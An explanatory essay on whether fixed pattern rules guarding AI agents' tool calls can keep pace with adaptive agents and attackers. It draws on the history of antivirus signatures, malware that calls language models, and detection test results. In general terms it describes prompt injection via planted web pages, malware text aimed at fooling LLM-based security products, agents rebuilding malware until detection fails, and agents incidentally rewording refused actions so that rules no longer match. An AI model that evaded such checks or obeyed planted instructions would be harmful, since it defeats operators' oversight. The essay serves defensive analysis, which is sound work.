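# Can signature-style rule sets keep pace with adaptive language-model agents?

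## What does a signature-style rule for an agent check?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, such as a calendar, a file editor or a command line, and acting on what they return. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, an agent's mistake can do harm without a person acting on it, for example by deleting a folder or sending a payment. Developers therefore put a layer of software between the model and its tools, and much of that layer consists of rules.

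A signature-style rule is a fixed pattern that triggers when an input matches it. The pattern may be a plain string or a regular expression, which is a compact notation for a set of strings. Antivirus programs have long worked in much the same way. The pattern describes an action's surface form, meaning how it is written, but the people who install the rule care about the action's effect, meaning the change or disclosure it causes. An action's form usually indicates its effect, and whether these rules can keep pace with agents depends on how often it fails to.

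### From a request to a booked meeting

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to book half an hour with a colleague, Priya, on Thursday. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a popular way of connecting models to outside software, sets out the sequence. The program that runs the model asks a server which tools it offers and gets back names, descriptions and the arguments that each tool expects. The model picks a tool. The program then sends the server a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, and hands the result back to the model. For Priya's meeting the core of the call might look like this:

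```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "arguments": {
    "title": "Budget review",
    "start": "2026-12-10T14:00",
    "minutes": 30,
    "attendees": ["priya@example.com"],
    "notes": "Please bring the October figures."
  }
}
```

When the model produces this text, no calendar has changed yet. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe an open-source agent runtime they built around this gap. The model proposes an action, and the runtime determines whether and how it runs. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The program enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

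A rule can inspect the meeting request at several points. It can first check the incoming text, which includes the worker's request and anything the agent reads while carrying it out, such as the email in which Priya suggested Thursday. Text from outside needs checking because of prompt injection, where somebody plants instructions in a document or web page in the hope that the model will follow them. The agent may also load a skill file, a written procedure for a recurring job (here, perhaps, the office's conventions for booking rooms), and a rule can scan that file before the agent uses it. A rule can then check the arguments of the tool call. The calendar's result is also incoming text, and under Model Context Protocol guidance, developers should validate it before the model reads it.

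If the tool is a command line, a rule can also check the command about to run. This is harder than checking a calendar entry because one line of text may contain several commands. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for command rules in the coding agent Codex, Codex splits a simple chain of commands into its parts and checks each part separately. If the script contains variables, wildcards or other advanced features, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as a single item, without interpreting it.

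### One rule, taken apart

Say the office does not want passwords in calendar invitations, since every guest can read and forward them. An invented rule for the purpose, in simplified notation, might be:

```yaml
title: Password in a calendar invitation
field: arguments.notes
pattern: '(?i)\bpassword\b'
action: ask
test_cases:
  should_match: "The guest password is on the whiteboard."
  should_not_match: "Please bring the October figures."
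```

The software reads only the part of the call named in the field, so it would not check a password in the meeting's title. The pattern matches the whole word "password", in capitals or not. If it finds a match, the software holds the call for a person to review. Anyone who edits the rule can run the test cases to check quickly whether the edit broke it.

Priya's invitation goes through because its notes do not contain the word "password". An invitation with the whiteboard sentence triggers the rule, as intended. An invitation to a workshop on choosing a strong password also triggers it, although it discloses nothing. If the notes mention a "passphrase" on the whiteboard, the guests learn what the office wanted to keep from them, but the rule misses it because the writer used another word, without trying to hide anything.

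Published formats have much the same parts. In a Codex rule, the pattern is a list of words that must appear at the start of a command, and the decision is to allow, prompt or forbid. The author can add a justification, which Codex may show to the user, and examples that should and should not match, which Codex validates when it loads the rule. OpenAI's sample rule requires approval before the agent views a pull request (a proposed change to a code base). Its example of a command that should not match also views a pull request, but puts the option naming the code base before the word "view". This mismatch is intended, because the pattern must be an exact prefix.

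Agent Threat Rules (ATR), an open collection of detection rules for agents, requires more testing. According to the project documentation on Socket's package page, *agent-threat-rules*, each rule needs at least one text that it should catch and one that it should not, and a stable rule needs at least five of each. Every rule also has a severity, from informational to critical. The project's sample rule contains no verdict. The matching engine reports the rule's identifier and severity, and the surrounding software must determine the response.

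Test cases of this kind catch mistakes in the pattern, but they cannot reveal a wording that the rule's author never thought of. Adam Lin, who maintains ATR, acknowledged in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, a news report on the project, that the rules caught nothing in two collections of attack prompts, even though every rule had passed its own tests.

### YARA, Sigma and ATR

The format comes from the study of malicious software. Victor Alvarez of VirusTotal released YARA in 2013 as a tool for describing families of malware. A YARA rule combines strings of text or raw bytes in a logical expression. The introductory example in the YARA documentation labels a file as a particular piece of malware if it contains at least one of three strings. The approach is still in active use. In *YARA-X is stable!*, Alvarez (2025) announced the first full release of a successor and put the original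 into maintenance mode.

Sigma applies the idea to security logs, which record logins, running programs and other activity on computers. SigmaHQ maintains the main collection, which has more than 3,000 rules, and describes Sigma as doing for log files what YARA does for files. An analyst writes a rule once, and a converter translates it into the query language of whichever log-search product an organisation uses. Before Sigma, analysts had no standard way to share a good search.

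ATR presents itself as the next in this line. According to its documentation on Socket, it needs a separate format because Sigma has no built-in way to represent a tool call's arguments or the text a model reads, and YARA has none for events that occur while an agent runs. In May 2026 the project had more than 400 rules, with prompt injection by far the largest category. Help Net Security reports that Cisco runs a set of them in production and that Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents updates its copy weekly. Depending on the test, the rules catch anywhere from none to all of the attacks.

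### Denylist, allowlist and referral

A rule set needs a default for calls that no rule matches. A denylist blocks calls that match its patterns and either allows the rest or sends them to review. An allowlist allows what the operator has permitted and either blocks the rest or sends it to review. The 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends an allowlist for firewalls, so that they refuse all incoming traffic that nobody has expressly permitted.

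Agents usually have a third outcome, referral, in which the software pauses and asks a person. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. But people tire of questions, and the referral can instead go to a language-model judge, a language model that decides whether a proposed action should go ahead. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

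Products combine deny, ask and allow rules differently. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Docker's agent software also starts with the denylist but checks the allowlist before the ask list, so a call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule proceeds without a prompt. Under Claude Code's order, the same call would wait for approval. Codex applies the strictest verdict among all matching rules. Agentao, from Jin and colleagues, starts with built-in refusals and the current run's restrictions, then checks the host's own rules and presets. If nothing matches, it prompts for tools that require confirmation and allows the rest.

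That last step matters more than the order of the lists. Because the rules match an action's wording rather than its effect, a dangerous action phrased in a new way can fall outside a deny pattern and get through unless something else stops it. With an allow list, new phrasing that matches no pattern leads to a question for the user or a delay, which is a nuisance when the action is harmless.

### Signatures, heuristics and behaviour

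NIST's 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which predates language-model agents, defines a signature as a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. Signature-based detection compares these patterns with events as they occur. NIST rates the method as very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against unknown threats and many variants of known ones. For example, a signature for a malicious attachment's file name fails when the attacker adds one digit to the name.

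Heuristic detection flags inputs that share general traits with known bad ones, even without an exact match. Behavioural detection checks what a program or agent does as it runs. In the calendar example, a signature checks for the word "password". A heuristic might flag any long jumble of letters, digits and symbols in the notes, because passwords tend to look like that. A behavioural monitor might raise an alert when an agent opens the password manager and, a minute later, sends an invitation to someone outside the company.

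In practice, the boundaries between signatures, heuristics and anomaly detection are not always clear. In *MCP security risks*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, Mooney suggests searching tool-call logs for punctuation that joins commands, because it seldom appears in ordinary arguments. The pattern is fixed, as in a signature, but it is used as a heuristic. Mooney also sets up alerts for when the number of calls to a server departs from its usual level, or when an argument's content differs from that of past arguments. NIST classes comparisons with a profile of normal activity as anomaly-based detection. Such comparisons can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but they often produce many false alarms, and analysts may struggle to work out why an alert went off.

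### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Three numbers describe how well any of these detectors performs. Suppose the office sends 10,000 invitations in a year, of which 100 disclose a password, and the password rule gives these invented results:

| | Rule triggers | Rule stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses a password | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

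Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful cases that the rule catches (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (80 out of 179, or about 45%). More than half of the alerts are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, because harmless invitations are so much more common than harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 invitations disclosed a password, the same rule would catch 8 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, and precision would drop to about 7%.

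If the office added more words to the pattern, the rule would catch more disclosures but also interrupt more workshops. NIST says that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and that no setting eliminates both.

Many of the test collections behind published scores contain only attacks, so they can measure recall but not a false-positive rate. The ATR documentation on Socket acknowledges this and records the missing rate as zero. A "0.0%" beside one of these collections therefore means that the rate was not measured. The perfect precision listed with it also means little, because any alert on an attack-only collection is correct.

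### Why people use such rules anyway

Matching a pattern takes little computation. NIST calls signature-based detection the simplest method because it only compares the current item, such as a log entry, with a list of strings. This avoids the delay and expense of having a second model read each tool call in a long task.

The same command also always gets the same verdict under the same rules, so developers can test a rule before relying on it. OpenAI supplies a testing command that takes a proposed command and returns the strictest decision, the rules that matched and any justification included with them. When a rule stops an agent, the user can see which line of which file was responsible and dispute or change it, which is much harder with an alert from a statistical profile.

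### An adversary's rewording and an agent's detour

Signature-style rules work as long as harmful actions keep taking the forms that the patterns describe. Variation in those forms has two different sources.

An adversary can reword an attack to evade a rule, which means carrying out an action the rule was meant to catch without triggering it. In 2007, NIST described evasion as changing the format or timing of an activity while keeping its effect. An adaptive adversary also learns how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. When the target is an agent, the adversary may only need to write a web page that the agent will read, and the agent then composes the tool call itself.

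The other source is the agent itself, when it tries another route to finish its task. Jin and colleagues treat the model as an unreliable component that may misunderstand a policy or choose an unsafe action, not as a malicious party. In their runtime, a refusal does not end the task. The software adds a message about the denied call to the text that the model reads, and the model proposes something else, up to a fixed number of rounds. Other systems have similar loops. Model Context Protocol recommends returning tool errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry, and Claude Code can pass along a user's reason for refusing and continue working. This is sensible design, since an agent that gave up at the first badly formatted date would be of little use. But every refusal is also feedback, and the next proposal may happen to take a form that no rule covers. Such incidental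 evasion involves no intent to get around a rule, and neither did the "passphrase" invitation.

A rule set needs different evidence against an adversary than for an agent doing ordinary work. An adversary looks for whatever the list leaves out, so one gap may be enough, and a high score on last year's attacks is weak evidence about next year's. An agent doing ordinary work probably writes most commands in familiar ways, and a rule that covers those ways can prevent much harm. Anthropic makes only this more modest claim for its own shell rules. A deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces, but it is not a security boundary around the program that the command runs.

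## How did malware outgrow fixed signatures, and how did defenders respond?

Antivirus companies faced the gap between what code looks like and what it does decades before anyone wrote rules for agents. The first viruses for personal computers, in the 1980s, spread by copying themselves exactly, so every infected file contained the same machine code. An analyst with one sample could pick out a short run of bytes that ordinary programs did not contain, and a scanner could then search a disk for it. Virus Bulletin, a British trade journal, printed these strings so that readers could add them to their scanners.

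Virus writers could also read the journal, and they only had to change a few instructions to break an exact match. Vendors responded with wildcards, which are positions in a pattern that match any byte. A pattern with wildcards can match a whole family of closely related viruses, as long as the rest of the code stays the same.

### Encrypted, oligomorphic and polymorphic viruses

Cascade, a virus from 1987, encrypted most of its code with a key that varied from file to file, so two infected files had few bytes in common. A computer cannot run encrypted code, so each copy also needed a short unencrypted routine, the decryptor, to restore the rest. Cascade's decryptor hardly changed between copies, and vendors wrote signatures for it instead. This gave them fewer bytes to work with, and because different viruses could share a decryptor, a match did not always identify the virus.

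Virus writers then began to vary the decryptor. An oligomorphic virus assembles its decryptor from a small stock of interchangeable parts. Whale, which appeared in 1990, had a few dozen decryptors, and Memorial, an early virus for Windows 95, had 96. A vendor could still list every decryptor. It could also write a signature for each part, group the interchangeable parts, and search files for a chain with one part from each group.

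A polymorphic virus generates a new decryptor for each copy, and there are far too many possible versions to list. This works because a program can reach the same result in many ways. For example, it can double a number by multiplying it by two or by adding it to itself. Mark Washburn wrote the first known polymorphic virus, 1260, in 1990. In 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger circulated a mutation engine that others could attach to their own viruses, which meant that making a polymorphic virus took much less skill.

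Once decrypted, the main part of a polymorphic virus was the same in every copy, so defenders exposed it with an emulator, a simulated computer inside the antivirus program. The scanner runs a suspicious file in the emulator, where it can do no damage. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the decryptor restores the main part in simulated memory, and the scanner finds it there with an ordinary signature, without having to recognise the decryptor. Emulation takes far more computing than a string search, so the scanner must give up on each file at some point, and a virus that stalls for long enough may get through.

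### Metamorphic code and the turn to behaviour

Emulators have much less to detect in metamorphic code. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole program each time it copies itself, including the code that does the rewriting, so there may be no stretch of code common to every copy, even in memory. The best-known example is Simile, also called Etap or MetaPHOR, which a virus writer known as Mental Driller released in March 2002. Roughly 90% of its code was for rebuilding the virus.

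The remaining tenth of Simile behaved much the same from copy to copy. Each copy searched the computer's drives for programs to infect, skipped about half of them at random, and displayed a message on certain dates. It also skipped files that looked like the bait antivirus researchers leave out to collect samples, so its author had evidently studied how defenders worked.

Against viruses like this, vendors relied more on heuristics. A scanner might flag a program that starts running from an unusual place in its file, as infected programs often do. It might also convert equivalent instructions to a standard form before comparing them. Engines like Simile's were also hard to write, and metamorphic viruses remained fairly rare.

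Defenders also tried watching what programs did. Behaviour blockers are as old as encrypted viruses. Ross Greenberg released one, FluShot Plus, in 1987. It stayed in memory and warned the user when a program tried something suspicious, such as altering another program. But installers and updates also alter programs, so the user had to decide each time whether to worry.

Symantec's SONAR, added to Norton products in 2007, took that decision away from the user. It was based on technology from WholeSecurity, which Symantec had bought two years earlier. SONAR weighed hundreds of attributes of a running program together, including some that counted in the program's favour. Legitimate software often lists itself among the installed programs, for example, or puts a shortcut on the desktop. A virus that rewrites all its code must still infect files, so SONAR could judge it by its behaviour even when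 no signature matched. But a program must be running before anyone can observe its behaviour, and it may do some harm first.

By then attackers had found an easier way to vary their malware than with a metamorphic engine. The gang behind the Storm worm, which began spreading in 2007, kept its rewriting software on its own servers and released altered copies many times a day. Analysts could collect the copies but not the rewriting software, which they had been able to study in earlier viruses. Signature updates that reached customers once a day were too slow to keep up with the new copies.

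Vendors turned to cloud lookups, which McAfee introduced in 2008. The antivirus program computes a short fingerprint of an unfamiliar file and sends it to the vendor's server, which returns the latest verdict. The server can also report the file's reputation, such as how many customers have it and when it first appeared. Symantec added reputation scores to Norton in 2009. This approach makes newly altered malware stand out, because it has no history, while a popular program has the same fingerprint on millions of computers. The drawback is that a legitimate program also has no history on the day it is released.

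Over these two decades, defenders kept switching to matching on features that attackers found harder to vary. An encrypted virus could change its main part but needed a working decryptor. A polymorphic virus could change the decryptor but had to restore the same main part, and a metamorphic virus could change both but still had to infect files. Attackers have almost no control over a file's history. Vendors kept using signatures as they adopted these methods. Each method made more work for attackers, and usually for defenders too, but none settled the matter, since computer scientists had already proved that no scanner can be right about every program.

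### Malware that calls a language model

Simile's author needed rare skill to build an engine that could rewrite a program without breaking it, but a language model will rewrite one on request. In June 2025 Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, describes a variant meant to replace its entire source code every hour, which would make it metamorphic without an engine of its own.

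PROMPTFLUX was still experimental. In one version the author had switched off the self-updating function and limited the number of requests to Gemini, and Google found that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network. Even in a finished version, each rewrite would have had to preserve a decoy installer, the key that gave access to Gemini, and the instructions for the next rewrite. A scanner could look for any of these, and a network monitor could detect a script contacting a language model. The malware also depended on Gemini, which Google runs, and Google disabled the assets behind the malware.

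Google Threat Intelligence Group has since described other malware that uses a model in some way. The February 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers HONESTCUE, and the May 2026 edition adds CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. The table gives the main cases from the three reports.

| Malware | What the language model does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
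| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts for ransomware while it runs | Proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Writes a second stage that fetches other malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system information | Used against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Helps search an infected computer for passwords and keys | Seen in real attacks |
| CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM | Wrote filler code for the malware's developers | Used against Ukrainian organisations |

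None of the malware that these reports place in real attacks used a language model to rewrite itself. PROMPTSTEAL, used by the Russian government-backed hacking group APT28, came closest to changing its form. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this its first sighting of malware querying a language model in a live operation. The commands came from the model, so a scanner could not find them in the program, but the program did contain the requests to the model as fixed text.

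HONESTCUE's requests show why matching such text can be difficult. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that they probably wouldn't look malicious to anyone without the surrounding malware, because they are for a short, fairly ordinary program. The resulting code runs in memory and leaves no copy on the disk. One account submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, possibly to find out which versions the engines caught.

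The filler code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM serves an older purpose, to make a malicious program look ordinary. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. In CANFAIL, comments written by the model identify blocks of code that are never used. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the developers probably asked for large amounts of inactive code. This filler may confuse a heuristic that weighs suspicious traits against ordinary ones, but checking the daylight-saving setting so many times is itself unusual.

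FRUITSHELL, another family in the November 2025 report, contains text intended to get it past security products that use a language model. Google had seen it in real operations. A virus of the 1990s could hide from a scanner or stall it, but could not give it instructions.

### Did existing detection catch it?

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's endpoint protection, and about 97% existed only in test environments and on VirusTotal. The company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. McBroom concludes that AI changes how attackers write the code but not how it executes, so behavioural detection works as before.

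That is a vendor's assessment of its own products. The collection was also broad and included malware that merely posed as a well-known AI brand, which provides little evidence about rewriting. Still, the conclusion fits the older history, because a program meant to steal passwords has to steal them however a model rewrites it.

In a case from June 2026, an intruder logged in to a company's network with stolen credentials and ran a script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which listed the network's users and computers and was apparently written by a language model. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the security firm Huntress, says that signature-based antivirus is ineffective against a one-off script like this and recommends behavioural analysis. Although the script was new,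 the rest of the break-in followed a familiar pattern. The script did not rewrite itself, but an attacker can ask a language model for a different one for the next attack.

The most serious case so far resembles the Storm worm more than PROMPTFLUX. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard, that used agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were set up to repeat this until it went undetected. The operators then prepared it for live attacks. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Some of the malware also blocked security updates on the victim's computer, so new signatures would not arrive even if a vendor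 wrote them in time.

Existing products did catch these tools, since detections triggered the rebuilds, but the detections did not last. An espionage group used to need days or weeks of work to respond to a new signature, and Anthropic argues that AI has shifted that burden back to defenders. It says attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory", but gives no figures for how long a rebuild took. Its warning is mainly about static detections, which judge a file without running it. Anthropic does not establish that the rebuilt tools also escaped behavioural monitoring once running on a victim's computer.

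This is compatible with McBroom's finding. McBroom's team collected malware with a visible connection to AI, but the Russian group's agents worked on the attackers' side, so a file the agents rebuilt doesn't have to contain a request to a model, a key or any other sign of AI.

By November 2026 attackers were also using agents for the break-in itself. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that Google had found a system that examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that had not yet installed them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers were mostly exploiting known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale. As with the rebuilt malware, the main change was that defenders had less time to respond.

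### How far does the comparison with agents hold?

Language-model agents can vary their commands even more easily than malware can vary its code. Simile's author devoted nine-tenths of the virus to producing new forms. A language model composes each command afresh, so its commands vary somewhat without extra effort, even when nobody wants them to.

An agent can vary its behaviour as well as its wording. Copies of a metamorphic virus differ in their code but do much the same things when they run, which is why behaviour blockers can catch them. Suppose the office agent from the calendar example reads a planted instruction to send the October figures to an outsider. It might attach them to an email, paste them into an invitation or put them in a shared folder. All these actions have in common is that the outsider ends up with the figures. The lesson from malware was to match what the attacker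 finds hardest to vary, which suggests that rules for agents should match the effect of an action rather than the behaviour that produces it.

Antivirus companies sent their signatures to every customer, so a virus writer could buy the product and test new code against it at home. ATR publishes its rules for agents along with their test cases, which lets outsiders find and correct mistakes but likewise lets an attacker try out wordings in private before sending one. An organisation can keep its own rules secret, much as antivirus companies used cloud lookups to move part of the verdict to a server that attackers could not inspect. Attackers could still submit files and see the results, and an agent's refusals give them similar feedback.

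The biggest difference is that defenders have more control over an agent than over a virus. A virus arrives as a program written entirely by the attacker, and the antivirus software has to work out what it will do. An agent's tool call is a request that takes effect only if the defender's software carries it out. The defender also chooses which tools to offer, and an agent with no way to make payments cannot gain one by rewording its tool calls. The Russian group's malware could freeze updates because it was running on the computer that needed them. An agent cannot freeze updates to its rules if the runtime keeps those rules where the agent's tools cannot reach.

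How much this helps depends on the tool. The calendar tool takes five arguments, each with a narrow meaning. A command-line tool accepts whole programs, which can hide their effects in all the ways virus writers discovered. Once the runtime approves and starts a program, a check on tool calls has nothing further to inspect. The defender is then in roughly the same position as antivirus companies were, and needs an emulator, a behavioural monitor or limits on what the program can access.

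Agents are harder to police than malware in another respect. Legitimate programs seldom infect other files, so a behaviour blocker can treat that behaviour as a warning sign. Agents, however, send emails, delete files and pay bills because their users ask them to. A payment may be routine or a theft, depending on whether the request came from the user or from a planted web page, and the tool call can be identical. Reputation is also less useful. A file found on only one computer in the world deserves some suspicion, but almost every email an agent writes is unique.

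## How much did signatures, heuristics and behavioural detection catch?

Testers measure an antivirus product by running it on a collection of malware and counting what it misses. The score depends heavily on the age of the malware, because a vendor can only write signatures for malware it has already seen.

### Old malware and new malware

In *CloudAV* (2008), Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian of the University of Michigan proposed moving antivirus scanning from people's computers to a central service that would run several vendors' engines on each new file. To test the idea, they measured how well the engines detected malware alone and together. They used 7,220 different malware samples collected over the year to November 2007 by honeypots (decoy computers that wait for attacks), spam traps and automated web browsing. They updated ten antivirus engines the day after the collection ended and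 did not update them again, so vendors had had up to a year to respond to the oldest samples and about a day for the newest.

| Detection rate | Last three months | Last month | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 89.2% | 84.0% | 78.5% |
| Trend Micro | 79.4% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| McAfee | 70.5% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Avast | 62.7% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Symantec | 60.8% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| Average of the ten engines | 73.9% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
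| All ten together | 96.7% | 95.0% | 94.4% |

Every engine did worse on samples from the last week than on those from the last three months. The collection grew by about 20 samples a day, so the last week holds perhaps 140, and a difference of a few percentage points there could easily be chance. Chance may explain Symantec's small recovery, but the overall decline is much too large for that. On average, a single engine caught 83% of the whole year's malware but 52% of samples no more than a day old.

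Running all ten engines raised detection to 98% for the year and 88% for the day-old samples. Most of the gain came from the second and third engines. On samples from the last week, a second engine raised average detection from 59.6% to 77.6% and a third raised it to 84.8%, while the tenth added less than half a percentage point. All ten missed the same 5.6% of those samples. Malware that is new to one vendor tends to be new to the others. If the engines' misses had been unrelated, two engines would have caught about 84% and ten would have caught practically everything.

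*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022) examines this overlap on a much larger scale, using 25 million VirusTotal reports from a decade of scans. Some engines agree with each other far more than others do, and the groupings shift over time. Vendors copy each other's verdicts and license each other's technology, but Joyce and colleagues found that these links explain less of the agreement than researchers had assumed. They point out that counting engines as independent votes overstates the evidence. The same presumably applies to counting two sets of agent rules as independent when both were written from the same published attacks.

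Oberheide and colleagues also measured how long signatures took to arrive. Using a year of weekly McAfee signature files, they looked for the first file that detected each sample. The average wait was 48 days. This figure has been cited more widely than it should be, since it describes one vendor and only the 5,147 samples that McAfee eventually detected. It leaves out the other 2,073, or 29% of the collection, which still had no detection when the year ended. Some of those had only just appeared, but others must have been waiting for months. People who maintain rules for agents face the same kind of delay.

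Ten engines also make more mistakes than one. The researchers collected 12 harmless files, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools, that at least one engine had wrongly flagged. They then varied how many engines had to agree before the service blocked a file:

| Engines that must agree | Malware detected | Harmless files blocked, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 12 |
| 2 | 96.3% | 5 |
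| 3 | 95.2% | 2 |
| 4 | 93.9% | 0 |

Removing every false alarm in the set lowered recall by less than four points, which is a good trade-off. But the researchers picked these files because an engine had flagged them, so the table gives no false-positive rate, and zero false alarms out of 12 is weak evidence of how many to expect in a much larger set of harmless files such as printer drivers.

The service also ran for more than six months on a university campus, where it produced a case familiar to anyone who guards agents. Several engines flagged PsExec, a tool that both intruders and administrators use to run commands on remote computers. The operators cleared it after checking that the user was a known network administrator and that the command was unremarkable. They could not have learned either fact from the file itself.

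By 2007 commercial engines used heuristics as well as signatures, and the study gives one combined figure for both. The service also included two behavioural engines, but the results don't include their detection rates. Measuring what each method contributed required a test with the signatures removed.

### Freezing the updates

The Austrian testing institute AV-Comparatives did nearly that in its *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, which ran from 2009 to 2015. It froze the products first and collected the malware afterwards, the reverse of the order in the Michigan experiment.

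AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) tested antivirus products offline, with their updates frozen at 1 March 2012, on 4,138 samples that had appeared around 2 March, one per variant. Vendors could not have written signatures for these particular files, but a scanner could still detect them by heuristics or by a generic signature broad enough to match new members of a known family. The results count both as "heuristic" detection, so some of the reported detections came from generic signatures.

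Scanning alone caught between 47% (AhnLab) and 95% (Qihoo) of the samples. For the eleven vendors that had asked for a second stage, the testers ran the samples the scanner had missed to see whether the product's behavioural protection stopped them. The table shows some of the results and the combined scores from two later tests.

| Product | 2012, scan only | 2012, with behavioural protection | 2012 false alarms | 2014, combined | 2015, combined |
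|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 82% | 97% | 4 | 98% | 99% |
| Kaspersky | 90% | 97% | 9 | 97% | 92% |
| F-Secure | 82% | 91% | 4 | 88% | 93% |
| ESET | 87% | 87% | 2 | 90% | 86% |
| Avast | 77% | 87% | 14 | – | 67% |
| PC Tools | 53% | 82% | 22 | – | – |
| GFI | 51% | 51% | 79 | – | – |
| Microsoft | 77% | – | 0 | 75% | 53% |
| Qihoo | 95% | – | 149 | – | – |

Out of every 100 new samples, Bitdefender's scanner missed 18, and its behavioural protection then stopped about 15 of those. PC Tools' behavioural protection also made up for much of its scanner's weakness. Behavioural protection added nothing for ESET, G Data, Avira or GFI.

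The testers judged that behavioural analysis contributed little in half or more of the products, a count that includes products with no analyser. Of the eleven products in the second stage, seven gained six points or more, although vendors with a poor analyser had good reason not to take part. A fairer conclusion seems to be that behavioural detection could add a great deal in 2012, but many vendors had not yet built it well. Some analysers warned the user about a threat and then did nothing. Others removed a file that the malware had created but left the main program running, which AV-Comparatives did not count as a block. The testers still preferred a product that caught malware in the scan, before it could run.

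Qihoo caught 95% but raised 149 false alarms, while Microsoft caught 77% and raised none. ESET caught 87% with only two, so a high detection rate did not require many false alarms. The false-alarm counts come from an ordinary scan of clean files earlier that month and do not include anything the behavioural layer might have blocked by mistake.

AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) checked the behavioural layer for false alarms using 200 popular software packages and found no extra ones. The last test in the series, AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), repeated the check with 100 packages and got the same result. Popular packages are an easy test, however, because vendors have probably tried them already.

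The protection scores in these two tests combine heuristic and behavioural detection. They ranged from 57% to 98% on 1,200 new samples in 2014, and from 47% to 99% on 1,463 in 2015. Bitdefender had the top score in both years. Microsoft fell from 75% to 53%, but the tests used different malware, so there is no way to tell whether its product got worse or the samples got harder.

Some of the scores include many cases where the product left the decision to the user. The testers gave half a point when a product asked whether to let a program run and the wrong answer would have let the malware change the system. In 2015 Emsisoft blocked 777 samples outright, asked about 667 and missed 19, for a score of 76%. Protection would have been 99% for a user who always refused and 53% for one who always clicked "allow". The protection from an agent runtime that refers doubtful tool calls to a person similarly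 depends on how carefully that person reads the question.

Vendors complained that the frozen tests cut their products off from the cloud services they relied on, which AV-Comparatives dismissed as a "marketing excuse". In June 2012, three months after the samples appeared, some cloud-dependent products still missed many of them. The testers said this was because cloud services mostly hold lists of known malware and help little with a file nobody has seen. By 2015 the gaps were smaller, but a few still took weeks to close. The vendors were right that the tests didn't reflect the protection customers normally got, since few people use an antivirus product that never updates. But freezing a product is one of the best ways to measure what it catches before an update arrives. AV-Comparatives lists no test of this kind after 2015.

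### Whole products in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly let a product use all its protection features. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 samples in March, in stages that partly show how the products caught them. The testers scanned each sample first without an internet connection and then with one. They then ran any sample that both scans had missed, still with a connection, and counted a miss unless the product prevented or reversed all of the sample's changes.

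| | Offline scan | Online scan | After running the rest | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 products | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% | 99.93% | 16 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 99.97% | 14 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |

The average product missed 880 of the 10,000 samples offline and 320 online, but only 21 once the malware was running. The final stage stopped more than nine in ten of the samples that the online scan had missed. Behavioural detection was probably responsible for most of that improvement, but not all of it, because a product could also consult its cloud service again at that point.

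Panda depended most on the later stages. Its offline scanner missed nearly half of the samples, but the complete product stopped more than 99%. It also raised by far the most false alarms, yet it protected less well than Kaspersky, which raised two.

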